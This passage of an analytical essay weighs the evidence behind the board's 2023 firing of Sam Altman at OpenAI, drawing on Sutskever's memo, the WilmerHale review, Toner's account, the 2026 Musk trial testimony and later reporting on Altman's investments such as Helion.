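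Toner testified at the trial that one starting point was Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. So Sutskever probably raised the subject and the directors then asked for the memo. The Journal reported his approach correctly but left out the directors' request, which makes the memo look more like one man's campaign than it was. Weingarten's denial is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony, unless he meant that Sutskever never formally approached the whole board.

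In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared leaks and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Pachocki's promotion therefore can't be the whole explanation, because Sutskever's doubts were much older. This also means he had made up his mind before he compiled the memo.

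The bigger weakness is that most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, the chief technology officer, according to his testimony. In one section of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to her about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about sending a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to a safety board. Sutskever never asked Kwon about this, and he admitted that, in hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He didn't speak to several other people named in the memo either, and said that it hadn't occurred to him.

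He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had learned no facts that changed his view. Murati's lawyer told the Times it was "flat wrong" to say she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its decision. Murati said she had given directors feedback when they asked for it, and that Altman had already heard all of it.

If the examples in the Journal article were largely the ones in the memo, many came from one colleague's records and were accepted by another who trusted her, so their number makes the case look broader than it was. The examples could still be true. A screenshot of Altman's own messages is evidence no matter who supplied it, though it can mislead without the rest of the conversation.

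Sutskever did have firsthand knowledge of the Pachocki affair. He said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he considered that lying, his own lawyer objected, and he never answered. Altman's defence is that he gives people roles for a time and then changes them. That could explain some of the conflict, but not if he told the two men different things at the same time.

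The deposition helps Altman a little on the question of Toner. Sutskever thought her paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman could therefore have truthfully said that at least one director had wanted her gone. The allegation is that he attributed that view to McCauley, who did not hold it.

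Sutskever had little financial reason to damage OpenAI. He still held a stake in the company and believed it was probably paying his legal fees.

### The WilmerHale review and Toner's account

WilmerHale's lawyers had examined Altman's removal well before Sutskever testified. They reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that "a breakdown in trust" between the board and Altman led to his dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

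The lawyers criticised the board for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to its concerns. But they found that its announcement of 17 November, which said Altman had not been "consistently candid", accurately described its reasons. They concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Hartree thought "mandate" in that last phrase probably meant a legal obligation. A board can be free to dismiss someone without being obliged to, so on that reading the phrase does not clear Altman. The published findings do not include a judgment on whether the directors were right to distrust him. WilmerHale was assigned to review the removal, so its review is no evidence either way about Loopt or YC.

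Hartree also reasoned that at least five directors had read the full report and still wanted Altman in charge, which they wouldn't have if it had described something egregious. That is fair, but it depends on what the directors saw. Altman later told The New Yorker that the new directors had received oral briefings, and a person involved disputed even that.

*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers Toner's May 2024 podcast interview, in which she said that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright. She said the board learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

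Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. He said that OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be a low-key release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily because that was quicker, and that he had no financial interest in it. Taylor and Summers replied that the old board had asked them to serve, and that their first act was to commission an outside review.

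The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule about what he had to report. Toner's claim about safety processes is more serious, since the board was supposed to oversee them, but she gave no details. Her claim doesn't contradict WilmerHale's findings, because directors can distrust what a chief executive tells them about safety without thinking the products are unsafe.

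### How the career story became evidence

Sutskever made the comparison with YC part of his case against Altman before any newspaper printed it. He wrote in his memo to the directors that YC had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". Sutskever said in his deposition that he got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. He did not check it with Lightcap.

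The directors were therefore reading a thirdhand account of Altman's time at YC, and it resembled their own complaints about him more closely than the later reporting does. The Journal's sources at YC complained about Altman's absence, side projects and self-interest. Neither they nor Graham, who denies that YC fired Altman, said he set colleagues against one another.

Toner made the same comparison in public. She said that YC had fired Altman and that Loopt's managers had twice asked for his removal over "deceptive and chaotic behavior". The quoted phrase is the Journal's, and she attributed both stories to "the reporting" since November. She had no direct knowledge of either company, so her remarks aren't independent confirmation. Some people who later retold the story wrongly said that Loopt fired him.

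Musk's lawyers took up the theme at the trial in spring 2026 to show that Altman was untrustworthy. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that they used older criticism from his career alongside testimony from former OpenAI colleagues. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried to raise The New Yorker's investigation, the judge quickly stopped him, Tech Brew reported.

### Are these ordinary complaints?

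Hartree's rule that a journalist could find a handful of anonymous complaints at almost any large company applies to OpenAI as much as to Loopt. Graham has made a similar point about Altman's character. In a late April post quoted by The Ringer (2026), he wrote that Altman was "not qualitatively different from other powerful people" in Silicon Valley, which is reassuring only to the extent that one thinks well of those people.

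The best reply, which Hartree himself raised, is that the directors alleged a pattern, so it may be a mistake to look for one decisive incident. Toner likewise told the court that there was "no one single cause". As at Loopt, small untruths could add up to a loss of trust, and the problem was worse because Altman was, by Toner's account, the board's main source of information about the company.

Hartree was sympathetic to this but wanted "lots of solid evidence of medium-grade misconduct", and in 2024 he found much of the evidence ambiguous. The accusation that worried him most came from Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years. Irving wrote under his own name that Altman had always been nice to him but had "lied to me on various occasions".

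More named accusers emerged at the trial. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Molo confronted Altman with a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" and with statements by seven former OpenAI officials that he wasn't trustworthy. Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo asked again whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so."

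Hartree was imagining five unhappy people at a company that might employ tens of thousands. Seven is a lot for OpenAI, which had 770 employees in November 2023, and these critics had held senior positions. But Musk's lawyers chose which testimony to emphasise, and some of the witnesses had lost a bitter fight with Altman. The separate incidents also have to be true to form a pattern, and some of the testimony overlaps because Sutskever relied on Murati.

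On 18 May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit found for OpenAI because he had sued after the statute of limitations had expired. It did not decide whether Altman had been candid with his board.

### Why he came back

The Journal reported that on a video call shortly after the firing, Chesky asked Altman what had happened, and Altman guessed that it was about Toner or Sutskever's complaints. Once Chesky was satisfied that no crime was involved, he called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and said, "Sam has the support of the Valley." Over the weekend, Conway and Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture capital investor, also backed Altman. Chesky and Conway advised him and made calls on his behalf.

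They were also lucky that Shear, the new interim chief executive, was a friend of Chesky's. Rogelberg reported that Chesky helped broker conversations between Shear, Altman and the company, and the Journal credited the two friends with helping to make Altman's return possible.

At Loopt, Altman's most important ally had a partner on the board. In November 2023, none of the allies seeking his return had a vote, so they could only put pressure on the directors. Nadella could apply by far the most. The employees' letter said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at its new subsidiary, so the 745 people who signed could threaten to leave with little fear of being out of work.

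The employees had their own reasons to sign the letter. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and buyers would not have paid that price for a company that had lost its chief executive and most of its staff. Toner thought some were protecting this money and others their jobs or colleagues, while some feared retaliation if Altman returned. These motives are plausible, and so is the simpler explanation that many thought he was good at his job. The letter shows how badly they wanted OpenAI to survive, but it's poor evidence of whether Altman was candid with the board, since few of them would have known what he told it.

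The directors also damaged their own case. The employees' letter complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". The directors had Sutskever's memo, but publishing it would have exposed Murati, who was by then interim chief executive and reportedly planning to rehire Altman. Executives warned the directors that the company would collapse without him. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that a collapse could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. The employees quoted a similar remark in their letter.

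Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He told the court that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, so his signature doesn't mean he had stopped believing his memo.

The employees and Microsoft probably mattered more than Altman's other friends. Chesky and Conway could advise him and carry messages, but they couldn't have emptied OpenAI of its staff. The Journal acknowledges the staff's loyalty but credits the "bigshot friends" in its headline.

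### The investments

In April 2026, the Journal published a report by Berber Jin and Kate Clark on Altman's personal investments. They wrote that some of the directors who fired him had felt they knew too little about his holdings to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI, but he had stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which had since done business with it. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises the report.

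The main example was Helion, the fusion company Altman had brought into YC. He proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. The deal would have made his own holding far more valuable. Some employees doubted the technology, and some avoided an internal channel for discussing the proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI declined to invest but agreed to an option to buy power from Helion. Helion has since mentioned that agreement to prospective investors.

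Altman had recused himself from the formal decision. When asked at the trial what that meant, he said the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. That left him free to suggest the deal. He confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth some $1.65 billion in late 2025. Helion said he had stepped down from its board in March so the two companies could explore working together.

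Molo also asked about OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit, a company in which Altman held a large stake. Altman said the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it.

On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited the Journal's reporting in a letter asking OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies. The committee gave the directors' ignorance of Altman's investments as the reason they asked him to step down in 2023. That goes too far, because the Journal reported this ignorance as one of several worries, and WilmerHale attributed the removal to a general loss of trust.

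The Helion report mostly raises a different issue from the 2023 article. An executive can have a serious conflict of interest while being completely open about it, and the report doesn't accuse Altman of lying to anyone. OpenAI's staff knew enough about his stake to worry, and the company turned the investment down. The closer parallel is YC, where colleagues complained that he kept his own fund while barring them from having theirs. His honesty is at issue only because earlier directors complained that he hadn't told them enough about his holdings.

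Taylor, still OpenAI's chairman, responded to the Journal by calling Altman "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. OpenAI's board has set up an audit committee to review conflicts and tightened its policy, but has not published the details. A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose some of them, because American companies going public must report significant dealings with their executives' other businesses. In September, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman considered it an "ill-advised moment to go public".
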